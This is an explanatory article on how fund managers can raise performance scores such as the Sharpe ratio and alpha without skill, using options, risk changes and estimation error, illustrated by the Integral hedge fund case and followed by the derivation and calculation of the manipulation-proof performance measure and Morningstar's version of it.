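# Gaming fund performance measures and the manipulation-proof performance measure

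## How funds are scored and what counts as manipulation

A fund performance measure reduces a fund's past returns to one number so that investors can compare managers. Most measures weigh the average return against an estimate of risk, and the best known is the Sharpe ratio. A manager who knows which measure investors use can raise it through trades that have nothing to do with picking good investments, such as selling options (contracts whose value depends on the price of another asset) or changing how much the fund borrows. The financial economists William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch analysed this gaming in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) and proposed a replacement, the manipulation-proof performance measure, which such trades do not raise on average.

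### The evaluator's problem

An investor choosing between funds often has little information beyond their past returns. From these, the investor must judge whether a manager has skill, meaning an ability to find investments that will do better than their market prices imply. This judgement matters because managers do seem to differ in skill. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2014) measured skill by the value a fund extracts from the markets. They estimated this value at about $3.2 million a year for the average mutual fund, and found large differences between managers that lasted for as long as ten years. They also found that investors place more money with the better funds, which then collect more in fees.

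A good record therefore earns a manager money, whether or not skill produced it. The rewards are especially large in hedge funds, which are private funds that face few limits on what they may trade. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2008) say that managers usually charge an annual fee of 1% to 2% of the money under management, plus a bonus that is most commonly 20% of any return above a set rate. A manager who charges a 2% fee and a 20% bonus on a $100 million fund, and beats the set rate by ten percentage points, earns roughly $4 million for the year, half of it from the bonus. Many of these funds disclose only audited statements of gains and losses, not their positions or strategies, so investors cannot easily check how the manager produced the returns.

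Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts to grade students on how many they ask. Students will probably ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning.

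### From returns to a score

A fund's return is the percentage change in the value of an investment in it over some period, counting any income. Its excess return is that figure minus the return on a risk-free asset, such as short-term government debt, over the same period. Take a fund with excess returns of +24% in one year and −8% in the next. The average is 8%. The standard deviation describes how far returns typically lie from their average (it is the square root of the average squared distance), and since both years lie 16 points from the average, it is 16%. The Sharpe ratio divides one by the other:

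Sharpe ratio = average excess return ÷ standard deviation of excess returns = 8% ÷ 16% = 0.5

For scale, the S&P 500 index of large US companies had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.45 from 1926 to 2000. This figure comes from *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (2002), a working paper by Goetzmann, Ingersoll and the two colleagues who also co-wrote the 2007 article.

Part of the ratio's appeal is that steady borrowing leaves it alone. If the manager above borrows at the risk-free rate and doubles every position, the excess returns become +48% and −16%, the average and the standard deviation both double, and the ratio is still 0.5. (Changing the amount of borrowing partway through the record is another matter.)

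The Sharpe ratio compares a fund with a risk-free asset. Investors also want to know how the fund compares with its benchmark, the portfolio that an investor without special information would hold, usually a market index. Alpha answers that question. The evaluator fits a straight line to the fund's excess returns and the benchmark's:

fund's excess return = α + β × benchmark's excess return + error

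Here β is the fund's sensitivity to the benchmark, and α is the average return that no fixed holding of the benchmark would have delivered. Suppose β is 0.5 and the benchmark's excess return averaged 6%. A fund that averaged 8% then has an alpha of 5%, which is 8% minus half of 6%. Rácz (2019) points out in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* that alpha alone leaves out the additional risk the manager took to earn it. Doubling every position with borrowed money would raise alpha from 5% to 10%. The information ratio accounts for the additional risk by dividing the fund's return over the benchmark by the standard deviation of that difference, so it is closely related to the Sharpe ratio.

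### Manipulation, skill, luck and false reporting

An uninformed manager knows nothing about future returns beyond what market prices already reflect, and so has no reason to depart from the benchmark for the investors' sake. Manipulation is trading that raises a fund's expected score without using information or benefiting the fund's investors. In Rácz's description of the idea behind the 2007 article, managers should not be able to raise their bonuses simply by knowing which measure the evaluator uses.

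Manipulation can look like skill because both produce returns that the benchmark alone did not provide. Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, distinguish the possible sources of such returns. A manager may forecast the benchmark's returns and adjust the portfolio accordingly, buy securities outside the benchmark, trade options on the benchmark, or trade the benchmark's own assets more often than the evaluator records returns. Guasoni and colleagues treat option trading and frequent trading as giving only the appearance of superior performance, because neither depends on superior information.

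Luck does not count as manipulation, because the definition refers to a fund's expected score. A manager who bets the fund on a coin toss and wins has a better score afterwards, but the bet did not improve the score the manager could expect beforehand. In practice, luck is hard to rule out. The t-statistic, a standard test of whether an average differs from zero, is the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of periods. A fund with an annual ratio of 0.5 therefore needs 16 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2, roughly the customary threshold. Even then, the result shows only that the fund earns more than the risk-free asset on average, which is also true of an ordinary index fund over a long enough period. In *Hedge Fund Wizards*, an article for a wider audience, Foster and Young warn that past performance makes it extremely difficult to tell financial wizards from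 lucky managers or outright frauds.

A manager can raise a fund's score by reporting false returns, without changing the portfolio. If the fund holds assets with no clear market price, the manager can spread a loss over several months of reports, which keeps the average return the same but lowers the standard deviation and so raises the Sharpe ratio. Some managers also misstate the value of assets that do have clear prices. Cici and colleagues examined the values that hedge fund advisors gave for their stock positions in 13F filings, the quarterly reports required of large US investment managers, and concluded that advisors misstate them on purpose. The misstatements smoothed reported returns and pushed small losses above zero, and they were more pronounced among advisors who supplied their own figures to commercial databases. Rácz treats smoothing alongside manipulation by trading. The two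 have a similar effect on the score, but they need different remedies because an auditor can catch a false price, while a manager who manipulates a score by trading can report every return truthfully.

Manipulation in this sense does not require bad intent. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, notes that managers may take on tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses, without explicitly aiming to game a measure. Some may believe in the strategy. Their scores still benefit, so an evaluator gains little by asking about motives.

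### A perfect analyst's Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio can misjudge skill even when nobody tries to game it. Goetzmann and colleagues showed this in the 2002 paper with an imaginary analyst who knows which companies in each industry will do best over the coming year, but not which industries will do best. For example, the analyst would know that General Motors would beat Ford, but not whether it would beat Intel.

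They ran this analyst through US share prices from 1981 to 1999, leaving out very small companies and shares priced under $5. Each year the analyst buys the better half of the companies in every broad industry group and sells the worse half short, which means borrowing the shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The year's return is the average return on the first half minus the average return on the second. With perfect foresight it can never be negative. (The sales pay for the purchases, so there is no risk-free return to subtract.)

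An equally weighted portfolio of the industry groups earned an average of 64% a year, with annual returns ranging from 46% in 1994 to 101% in 1999. The standard deviation was 15%, and the Sharpe ratio was only 4.26. Goetzmann and colleagues concluded that, in practice, Sharpe ratios for ordinary buy-and-hold share strategies range from about −5 to +5.

A Sharpe ratio of 4.26 is still more than nine times the long-run figure for the S&P 500, so investors using the ratio would arguably still have noticed this analyst. The results for single industries are harder to defend. The analyst earned an average of 82% a year in the group that the paper labels finance and 56% in the group it labels construction. Finance returned more in every one of the 19 years, yet its Sharpe ratio was 2.61, compared with 6.49 for construction.

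The cause is the standard deviation, which a surprisingly good year raises just as a surprisingly bad one does. Finance returned 195% in 1999, and that year widened the spread of its returns far more than it lifted their average. Throwing money away can therefore improve the score. If the analyst had discarded the part of the return above 70% in each of the combined portfolio's five best years, the average return would have dropped from 64% to 60%, and the Sharpe ratio would have risen from 4.26 to about 7.1. Goetzmann and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an analyst discards everything above the worst year's return and is left with identical returns every year, a standard deviation of zero and an infinite Sharpe ratio.

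The Sharpe ratio has a separate fault in poor markets. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, calls negative Sharpe ratios uninformative. For example, if two funds both average −4%, the one with a standard deviation of 10% scores −0.4 and the one with a standard deviation of 20% scores −0.2, so the more erratic fund ranks higher.

### From the 1966 ratio to the 2007 article

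Real managers cannot know in advance which returns to discard, but they can use options to sell their unusually large gains before they happen. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, explains in its guide *Options* that an option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price within a set period. The fixed price is called the strike price, and the buyer pays the seller a premium for the option. A call, which is an option to buy, is out of the money when its strike price is above the asset's current price. A put, which is an option to sell, is out of the money when its strike price is below the current price. For example, if an index is at 100, a fund that holds the index and sells a call with a strike price of 110 collects a premium now and gives up any rise beyond 110.

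William Sharpe introduced the ratio in 1966, as the reward-to-variability ratio, to evaluate mutual fund managers and predict their performance. According to Kidd, it began as a forward-looking tool for a single period, and users later renamed it and applied it to past returns. It rests on a theory in which the average and standard deviation of returns are enough to describe a portfolio, which is reasonable when returns follow a bell curve. Sharpe did not design it with options in mind. Options can cut off one side of the curve and stretch the other, so the average and standard deviation are no longer enough to describe the portfolio.

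Goetzmann and colleagues trace the early academic warnings about this problem to Henriksson and Merton in 1981 and Dybvig and Ingersoll in 1982. *Mean-Variance Theory in Complete Markets*, the 1982 paper, showed that the Sharpe ratio is of limited use for judging performance when payoffs do not move in a straight line with the market. Ingersoll later co-wrote the 2007 article. Maillard adds warnings from Leland in 1999 and Lhabitant in 2000, whose work on derivatives was subtitled "Why Beating the Market is Easy". In 2001 Spurgin showed that managers could improve their expected Sharpe ratio by selling off the upper end of their possible returns. In 2011 Kidd still described the ratio as the industry standard for measuring risk-adjusted return.

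The 2002 paper showed how high a Sharpe ratio a manager with no skill could reach by trading options, and what the returns of such a fund would look like, so that evaluators could recognise the pattern. Unusually for this literature, it proposed no new measure.

Five years later, the same authors extended the argument to other popular measures, including alpha, and this time proposed a replacement. In the abstract of the 2007 article, they report that gaming can have a substantial effect on these measures even when trading is expensive. They also report that a manipulation-proof measure exists under certain conditions and resembles the average of a power utility function over the fund's return history. In such a function, each further gain counts for less than the one before. They consider the case for the measure particularly strong for hedge funds, whose managers can use options freely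 and receive bonuses for gains without paying for losses.

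## Three ways to raise a score without skill

The 2007 article distinguishes three kinds of manipulation. The first is changing the shape of the fund's returns, usually with options. The second is raising or lowering the fund's risk partway through the evaluation period, depending on the record so far. The third is exploiting the errors evaluators make when estimating a score from a limited number of returns.

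### Changing the shape of returns

A fund that holds an index and sells options on it collects premiums every year in exchange for giving up its largest gains and accepting larger losses in a crash. Giving up the largest gains helps the Sharpe ratio, as it did for the analyst with perfect foresight. Accepting crash losses helps because investors pay more, relative to its probability, for a payment that arrives only after a crash than for one that arrives only after a boom. They value money more when they have just lost a lot of it, and a fund that sells puts collects the extra amount they pay.

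In the 2002 paper, Goetzmann and colleagues calculated how much such trades can raise the Sharpe ratio. They assumed an index that starts the year at 1, with an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility (annual standard deviation) of 15%, and an interest rate of 5%. Option prices follow the Black–Scholes formula, the standard pricing model, and the evaluator uses yearly returns. The index alone has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. A fund that sells 0.843 calls for each unit of the index, with a strike price of about 1.01, scores 0.731. A fund that sells 0.77 calls with a strike price of 1.12 and 2.58 puts with a strike price of 0.88 for each unit of the index scores 0.743.

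Selling 2.58 puts per unit of the index is a large bet. At Black–Scholes prices, the calls and puts together bring in about 4.7% of the fund's value at the start of the year. If the fund keeps that money in cash, its returns compare with the index's as follows:

| Index return | −20% | −10% | 0% | +10% | +20% | +30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund return | −36% | −5% | +5% | +15% | +19% | +21% |

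The index falls far enough to trigger the puts in fewer than 4% of years, so investors usually see a fund that does a little better than the index in ordinary years and lags it in very good ones.

No combination of options, however elaborate, can raise the expected ratio above 0.748 in this example. To find the ceiling, Goetzmann and colleagues used the fact that steady borrowing leaves the ratio alone. They could therefore fix the average excess return at any level and look for the payoff that reaches it with the least variance. For each possible outcome they compared the true probability with the probability that market prices imply, which is higher for crashes. The best payoff falls in a straight line as the implied probability rises relative to the true one, so the fund earns least in the outcomes where money is dearest. For an index that follows the Black–Scholes assumptions, the resulting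 ceiling is

S* = √(exp[((μ − r)/σ)² × T] − 1)

where μ is the index's expected return, r the interest rate, σ the volatility and T the length in years of the interval over which the evaluator measures each return. Here (μ − r)/σ is 0.667 and its square is 0.444. The exponential of 0.444 is 1.56, and the square root of 0.56 is 0.748.

A manager can achieve most of the possible improvement with ordinary options. The single call delivers 86% of it, and the call and put together deliver 96%. The exact strike price matters little. Goetzmann and colleagues found that calls with strikes 5% on either side of the current price still produce ratios of 0.716 and 0.694, and that using both produces 0.737. Options with strikes this close to the current price are easy to trade.

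An evaluator who took the ceiling of 0.748 at face value would rate the fund as highly as an index with an expected return almost two percentage points higher. The strategy that maximises the Sharpe ratio also yields the highest possible information ratio once the manager adds the benchmark to it. By the paper's formulas, a fund at the ceiling with the same average return as the index has a beta of 0.71 and an alpha of 3.2% a year.

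A simple defence for the evaluator is to measure returns more often. The best option strategy raises the ratio by 18.6% on yearly returns, but by only 1.4%, from 0.192 to 0.194, on monthly returns from the same index. Yearly scoring can also cost investors a lot of money. Goetzmann and colleagues consider a fund with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.6 whose manager discards high returns to improve the score. The manager would discard only about 5% of the fund's return under monthly scoring, but over 60% under yearly scoring.

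Some ordinary strategies produce returns with the same shape. Merger arbitrage is a common hedge fund strategy of betting that announced takeovers will go through. It usually earns a small gain but loses heavily when deals collapse. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Mitchell and Pulvino, which found that its returns resemble those of a fund that has sold options. They also cite evidence that shares in small companies behave, relative to an index of large ones, as if their holders had sold part of a put. In either case, a high Sharpe ratio may come partly from the shape of the returns, even if the manager has never traded an option.

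### Changing risk in response to the record

Halfway through an evaluation period, a manager knows half of the returns that will go into the score. The Sharpe ratio treats all the returns as if they came from one unchanging strategy, so the manager can raise the score by choosing how much risk to take in the second half based on the returns from the first.

Goetzmann and colleagues derived the best choice. Let S_h be the fund's Sharpe ratio so far and S* the highest ratio that the manager can expect from now on. The manager should then borrow more or less until the fund's expected excess return reaches

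target = past average excess return × (1 + 1/S_h²) ÷ (1 + 1/S*²)

Suppose the fund's past volatility is 15% and S* is 0.6. If past excess returns averaged 2%, S_h is 0.133 and the target is about 30%. If they averaged 14%, S_h is 0.933 and the target is about 8%. A manager who has done badly can therefore raise the score by taking more risk, and one who has done well by taking less, even though the same investments are available to both.

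With a ratio of 0.6, a target of 30% requires a volatility of 50%, more than three times the fund's past level. The rule mostly helps managers who have started badly. If 40% of the evaluation period has passed, the manager with the 2% record can expect a ratio of about 0.45 for the whole period by following the rule, compared with 0.40 by keeping volatility at 15%. The manager with the 14% record gains almost nothing (0.726 compared with 0.724).

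If the early average is negative, the formula no longer applies, and more borrowing always improves the score. With enough borrowing, the manager in this example can expect a ratio of about 0.43 however bad the start was, because the later returns are so large that the early losses barely count. Goetzmann and colleagues add that moderate borrowing gives most of the benefit. They compare the manager's position to owning an option, because a good start counts in full while a bad start does limited damage. This gives the manager a reason to prefer a volatile start.

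It is less clear whether managers behave this way. The 2002 paper cites a 1996 study by Brown, Harlow and Starks, who found that mutual funds that did poorly in the first half of the year took more risk in the second. Busse later disputed this using daily returns. For hedge funds, Brown, Goetzmann and Park found in 2000 that managers raised volatility when they fell behind other funds, but not when they fell behind a fixed benchmark. Managers who do gamble after a poor start may also have other reasons, such as fear of losing clients.

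### Exploiting estimation error

Evaluators must estimate a fund's true average return, risk and alpha from a record that may cover only a few years. A manager can choose trades that bias these estimates in the fund's favor.

The simplest trade uses only put options. Suppose a fund keeps its money in Treasury bills and each month sells a put with a strike price far below the current index, for a premium worth 0.2% of the fund. As long as every put expires worthless, the excess return is 0.2% every month. The standard deviation is then zero, the Sharpe ratio is infinite, and a regression on market returns shows an alpha of 2.4% a year with no sensitivity to the market. The fund's risk does not appear in its record until the index crashes.

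Such a record can last a long time. In the example with 2.58 puts, the index has just under a 4% chance of ending a given year below the puts' strike price, so a five-year record has about an 82% chance of containing no such year. Goetzmann and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators need much longer records for managers who can trade options than for those who cannot. If funds of this type close after their first crash, all those still open have excellent records.

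Estimates of alpha are also vulnerable because the standard regression assumes that the fund's exposure to the benchmark is constant. Suppose a manager expects the benchmark to earn an excess return of 6% every year and has no further information. In the first year the benchmark earns 12%, and so does the fund, which is fully invested in it. The manager then moves everything into cash for the second year. If the benchmark earns its expected 6% that year, the fund has averaged 6% a year and the benchmark 9%. A regression on monthly returns estimates a beta of about 0.5, halfway between the two years' exposures, and so gives an alpha of 6% minus 4.5%, or 1.5% a year. After a disappointing first year, the manager can produce the same effect by raising exposure.

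This trick works because the first year's return was unusual, and it becomes less effective over a longer record as unusual years average out. Guasoni and colleagues prove that the expected alpha from switching exposure this way shrinks as the record grows. They also show that, over many observations, switching produces a lower ratio of alpha to risk than the best option strategy. They conclude that such switching is unpromising for a manager without superior information.

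A related trick works on tests of market timing, the ability to hold more of the benchmark before it rises and less before it falls. Henriksson and Merton's 1981 test adds a term to the alpha regression that is positive only when the benchmark does worse than the risk-free asset. A fund that does well in those periods, given its usual exposure, appears to have foreseen them. A manager can get the same result without foresight by buying puts. The cost of the puts lowers the fund's alpha, so an evaluator has a chance of noticing the trick only by looking at alpha as well as timing.

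### The Integral funds

Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate the danger with Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund firm that boasted of having the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report they cite, its strategy relied partly on selling out-of-the-money puts on US share indices. Its co-founder, Conrad Seghers, told the Art Institute of Chicago that Integral could guarantee profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and would lose money only if the shares behind the options fell by more than 30%. Integral also took a share of any profits, a fee that works like a call sold by investors to the manager. Together, the puts and the fee gave investors' returns roughly the shape that maximises the Sharpe ratio.

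The funds collapsed in the autumn of 2001. The 2002 paper puts the museum's loss at nearly $43 million, but PLANSPONSOR's *Art Institute Sues Hedge Fund For Losses* (2001) describes $43 million as the amount the museum had placed with the firm and considered at risk. One fund holding $23 million of that had reportedly lost up to 90%. ThinkAdvisor's *Art Institute Paints a Smaller Picture for Hedge Funds in Investment Landscape* (2004) mentions only that the museum lost most of a $22.5 million investment. The museum's own lawsuit was still open at that point.

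Court records suggest that false reporting mattered at least as much as options. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged in its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*, filed in June 2004, that Seghers overstated the value of investors' holdings by 13% to 77% a month. It also alleged that from June to November 2000 the account holding most of the funds' assets was over 90% in cash or money market funds and made no trades until November. Selling options can hardly explain the reported performance in those months. But the SEC attributed more than $10.4 million of the later losses, between March and mid-July 2001, to trading in options on the Nasdaq 100 index.

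The funds' valuation method may also have made them look less risky than they were. Judge Jolly (2008), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Conrad P Seghers*, describes a contract under which the funds valued positions by assuming markets would stay at their current level until the positions expired, and spread the resulting gain or loss over the remaining months. For a fund that has sold puts, this would turn the premium into a steady monthly gain on paper. When the funds' administrator finally disclosed the method to investors, it added that at market prices the funds would be down by over 90%.

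A jury found against Seghers in March 2006. The SEC's *Conrad P. Seghers and James R. Dickey* (2006) announced the final judgment that September, which banned further violations of the fraud laws and imposed a $50,000 penalty. Seghers appealed and lost. Judge Henderson's *Conrad P. Seghers v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2008) upheld a permanent bar on his working with investment advisers. But the Fifth Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Conrad P. Seghers* (2010) let stand a decision that he did not have to repay over $900,000, because the SEC had not shown how much of the money came from the fraud. The verdict concerned inflated values and broker errors that Seghers had concealed from investors. If Integral had sold the same puts but reported every value honestly, its Sharpe ratio could still have misled the museum, and the SEC would not have had this case against Seghers.

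### How much gaming is worth

According to the abstract of the 2007 article, gaming matters even when trading is expensive. The option example makes this plausible, because a fund that sells one or two types of option a year pays little in trading costs. But nearly all of the gain in the example disappears when the evaluator switches to monthly returns.

Guasoni and colleagues studied the manipulation of alpha using the appraisal ratio, which is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the regression's error. This ratio determines the t-statistic of alpha just as the Sharpe ratio determines that of the average return, so a manager with a high appraisal ratio can look convincingly skilled within a few years. They derived an upper limit on the ratio, which depends on how far the payoffs available to the manager go beyond those that investors could get by holding the benchmark. With a single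 benchmark, the manager reaches the limit by holding the benchmark and selling out-of-the-money options on it.

If options trade at Black–Scholes prices, the limit is low for ordinary share indices. Guasoni and colleagues find that a manager would need thousands of monthly returns to show a statistically significant alpha, and that the chance of a negative alpha is close to one-half. For the index in the 2002 example, the best monthly appraisal ratio is about 0.032, so reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take roughly 3,900 months, or more than 300 years. With yearly returns, the best ratio is about 0.40, and 25 years would be enough.

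Banning options would not remove even this limited opportunity. A manager who sells some of the index whenever it rises during the month, and buys when it falls, can produce much the same returns as a fund that has sold calls. An evaluator who sees only monthly returns cannot tell the two apart. Guasoni and colleagues find that the alpha from such frequent trading can be large but is too risky for a manager to count on.

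Guasoni and colleagues acknowledge that these results are hard to reconcile with experience. Funds that held the S&P 500 and sold at-the-money calls on it (calls with a strike price equal to the current price) have earned large and statistically significant alphas. The researchers attribute this to market prices for options that were higher than the index's actual volatility justified. For example, a one-month at-the-money option costs about 2.3% of the index's value if it is priced for 20% volatility, and about 1.7% if it is priced for 15%. If the option is priced for 20% but actual volatility is 15%, the seller gains an average of about 0.6% of the index's value a month.

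Investors in the fund do receive that gain, so it fits the definition of manipulation less well than the other examples. They also bear the crash risk that option buyers may be paying to avoid. But earning the gain requires no forecast or special information, and investors could sell index options themselves or hire someone to do so cheaply. An evaluator whose benchmark contains only shares will credit the whole gain to the manager's skill.

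## Building and calculating a score that resists manipulation

Goetzmann and colleagues built their replacement by writing down what a score must do to resist manipulation, and then working out which formula qualifies. Rácz lists four requirements:

1. The score is a single number that ranks funds.
2. It depends on a fund's percentage returns and not on how much money the fund holds.
3. An uninformed manager cannot expect to raise it by departing from the benchmark, but an informed manager can.
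4. It is consistent with market equilibrium, in which prices have settled at levels where investors without special information are content to hold the benchmark.

The score must be a single number, which rules out methods that leave some funds unranked. It must also use percentage returns, so that a fund can't score well just because it is large. The other two requirements do more to determine the formula. To reward informed managers without letting uninformed ones gain, the score must average an increasing, concave function of each period's return.

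An increasing score rises when the return in any period is higher and the other returns stay the same. The analyst with perfect foresight could improve the Sharpe ratio by throwing away the best gains, but doing so would lower any score with this property. In a concave score, each further gain adds less than the one before, so a manager cannot raise the score just by borrowing more or by taking risks that bring no extra return. Averaging period by period makes the score additive over time, which means that each return counts separately and a manager has no reason to change the fund's risk because of a good or bad start.

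Finally, to be consistent with equilibrium, the function must be a power of the return. Power functions also suit the requirement about fund size, because an investor with such preferences ranks funds in the same order whether investing $1,000 or $1 million.

### The formula

The manipulation-proof measure is

Θ = [1 / ((1 − ρ)Δt)] × ln[(1/T) × Σ ((1 + r_t)/(1 + r_ft))^(1−ρ)]

Here r_t is the fund's return in period t, r_ft is the risk-free return in the same period, T is the number of periods, and Δt is the length of a period in years (1/12 for monthly returns). The risk aversion parameter ρ sets how heavily the formula penalises risk.

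The term in square brackets on the right is the average of a power function over the fund's history. The logarithm and the division turn this average into an annual rate. To an investor with the chosen ρ, a fund with a Θ of 5% is as attractive as a safe asset that pays five percentage points a year more than the risk-free rate (with continuous compounding). *The total benefit of alternative assets to pension fund portfolios* (Jackwerth and Slavutskaya, 2016) relates the measure to the certainty equivalent, which is the safe return that an investor values as much as a risky one.

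Suppose a fund returns +24% one year and −8% the next, when the interest rate is zero. With ρ = 2, the formula raises 1.24 and 0.92 to the power −1, which gives 0.806 and 1.087. Their average is 0.947, and the score is minus the logarithm of that, or 5.5%. With ρ = 3, the same returns score 4.4%. With ρ = 0, the formula doesn't penalize risk, and the score is 7.7%, the continuously compounded equivalent of the 8% average. At ρ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as ρ approaches 1, Θ approaches the average logarithm of the excess return. For this fund that is 6.6%, the annual rate at which its investors' money grew.

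If ρ is 1 or more, a fund that loses everything in a single period has a Θ of minus infinity, whatever it earned before. The fund in the 2002 paper that sold 2.58 puts per unit of the index would lose everything in a year when the index fell by about 38%.

### Why an uninformed manager cannot expect to gain

The central claim has a short proof. Let b be the benchmark's payoff at the end of a period for each dollar invested, and let x be the payoff of any other portfolio that costs the same. Let u be the power utility function, and u′(b) its slope at b, which is the value of a little extra money when the benchmark pays b. Because u is concave, its curve never rises above the straight line that touches it at b:

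u(x) ≤ u(b) + u′(b)(x − b)

Averaging over all possible outcomes gives

E[u(x)] ≤ E[u(b)] + E[u′(b)(x − b)]

The last term is zero because x and b cost the same. If investors are content to hold the benchmark, the price of a dollar in any outcome must be proportional to the probability of that outcome times u′(b). If a dollar in a crash cost less than this, for example, investors would buy crash protection until its price rose. The last term is therefore proportional to the price of x minus the price of b, which is zero. So no portfolio's expected utility, E[u(x)], can exceed the benchmark's, E[u(b)].

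The argument holds whatever x contains, so it covers options, borrowing and frequent trading. It does not apply to informed managers because they know more about the probabilities than prices reflect.

Over several periods, the average is a sum of terms that each depend on one period's return, so the benchmark is the best choice in every period, regardless of past returns. A manager with a poor record and one with an excellent record should both hold it, whereas under the Sharpe ratio the first would have an incentive to borrow heavily and the second to cut back. Managers cannot exploit estimation error either, because the average utility in a fund's record is an unbiased estimate of its expected utility under any strategy.

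The proof concerns the average inside the logarithm. Taking the logarithm doesn't change how two records rank, but it does change the score a manager can expect from a very short record. With only one return, ρ cancels out of the formula and Θ is the logarithm of the excess return, so a manager could raise the expected score by borrowing more than the chosen ρ would justify. The problem fades quickly as the record grows. With 60 monthly returns, the effect is roughly that of lowering ρ from 3 to 2.97.

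### An example with three outcomes

Suppose the interest rate is zero and an index returns −33.3%, 0% or +33.3% in a year, with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%. Its average return is 10% and its Sharpe ratio is 0.469. With ρ = 2, the average inside the logarithm is 0.95, so Θ is 5.13%.

The slope of the utility function is 2.25 in the crash, 1 in the flat year and 0.5625 in the boom. Multiplying each slope by its probability, then scaling the results so they add up to one, gives the price of a dollar in each outcome: 23.7 cents in the crash, 52.6 cents in the flat year and 23.7 cents in the boom. A dollar paid only in the crash costs more than twice its expected value of 10 cents, which is why selling crash protection looks attractive.

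A manager with $100 sells at-the-money puts on about $100 worth of the index, which brings in $7.90 at these prices. The manager invests $54 in the index and keeps the rest in cash, which produces the highest Sharpe ratio available in this market. The table compares this fund with four others.

| Fund | Crash | Flat year | Boom | Sharpe ratio | Θ (ρ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | −33.3% | 0% | +33.3% | 0.469 | 5.13% |
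| Half index, half cash | −16.7% | 0% | +16.7% | 0.469 | 3.79% |
| Index with doubled exposure | −66.7% | 0% | +66.7% | 0.469 | −3.92% |
| Put seller | −43.6% | +7.9% | +26.0% | 0.505 | 4.28% |
| Manager who foresees crashes and holds cash | 0% | 0% | +33.3% | 0.816 | 10.54% |

The put seller has the same average return as the index and a higher Sharpe ratio, but a lower Θ. Doubling the exposure leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged and turns Θ negative. Only the manager with real foresight beats the index on Θ.

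### Choosing the risk aversion parameter

In this example ρ = 2 matches market prices exactly. A real evaluator has to estimate it, and Rácz gives the formula:

ρ = [ln E(1 + r_b) − ln(1 + r_f)] / Var[ln(1 + r_b)]

where r_b is the benchmark's return. This is the benchmark's risk premium divided by its variance, both in logarithms. A benchmark with a premium of 8% and a volatility of 20% has a ρ of 0.08/0.04, or 2. The formula is exact only if the logarithms of returns follow a bell curve. For the three-outcome index, it gives 2.17 instead of 2.

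A wrong ρ lets uninformed managers gain by changing their exposure to the benchmark. If a fund keeps a constant share w of its money in the benchmark and the rest in cash, its expected score is approximately

Θ = w × premium − ρ × w² × variance / 2

If the right ρ is 2 but the evaluator uses 3, a fund that holds the benchmark scores 8% − 6%, or 2.0%. A manager who cuts exposure to two thirds scores 5.3% − 2.7%, or about 2.7%, without knowing anything about future returns. Setting ρ too low rewards borrowing instead. With ρ = 1.5, raising exposure by a third lifts the score from 5.0% to 5.3%.

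Some error in ρ is hard to avoid because nobody knows the benchmark's true premium. With a volatility of 20%, an estimate of the premium from 50 years of returns has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the estimated ρ is 2, the true value could easily be 1.3 or 2.7.

According to Rácz, the 2007 article uses values of ρ from 2 to 4 because they suit the amount of borrowing in most funds an evaluator would rank. Maillard notes that 2 and 3 are at the low end of the usual estimates of investors' risk aversion, which run to 10 or more. But those estimates describe how people feel about risk, whereas ρ in the manipulation-proof measure has to make the benchmark the best choice for someone without information. The benchmark's own premium and variance are therefore the better guide for choosing ρ.

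Even with the right ρ, a manager can manipulate the score if options cost more than the benchmark implies. In the three-outcome example, a fair price for an at-the-money put is 7.9 cents per dollar of the index. If the market price is 10 cents, a manager who holds the index and sells puts on a fifth of it raises Θ from 5.13% to 5.44%. At the fair price, the same trade would lower Θ to 5.01%.

This has happened in real markets. Using S&P 500 options data, Driessen and Maenhout (2007) found in *An Empirical Portfolio Perspective on Option Pricing Anomalies* that investors with power utility always did best by selling out-of-the-money puts and at-the-money straddles (a straddle combines a call and a put with the same strike price). The result held after accounting for trading costs, margin requirements and the possibility that the data contained too few crashes. The opportunity may have shrunk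 since then. According to *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* (2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, buyers of index options used to earn sharply negative alphas, but those alphas have been indistinguishable from zero over the past 15 years.

An investor whose preferences match ρ is better off in a fund that sells overpriced options, so the fund's higher score accurately reflects its value to that investor, even though it is not evidence of skill.

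### Morningstar's version

Morningstar, a firm that rates investment funds, was using almost the same measure before the 2007 article appeared. It adopted its risk-adjusted return for US funds on 30 June 2002, as Morningstar (2023) records in *The Morningstar Rating for Funds*. In the notation used here, the formula is

Morningstar risk-adjusted return = [(1/T) × Σ ((1 + r_t)/(1 + r_ft))^(−2)]^(−6) − 1

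for monthly returns. With ρ = 3, Θ is −6 times the logarithm of the same average, so Morningstar's figure equals e^Θ − 1. A Θ of 5% becomes 5.13%, and the two measures always rank funds identically. Morningstar describes its own risk parameter as 2, which is easy to misread because that parameter is one less than ρ.

Morningstar (2009) illustrates the calculation with two funds that both earn a compounded excess return of 9.38% over a year. One has monthly returns that alternate between 0.5% and 1%, and it scores 9.37%. The other has monthly returns between −1.5% and 3.82%, and it scores 9.10%.

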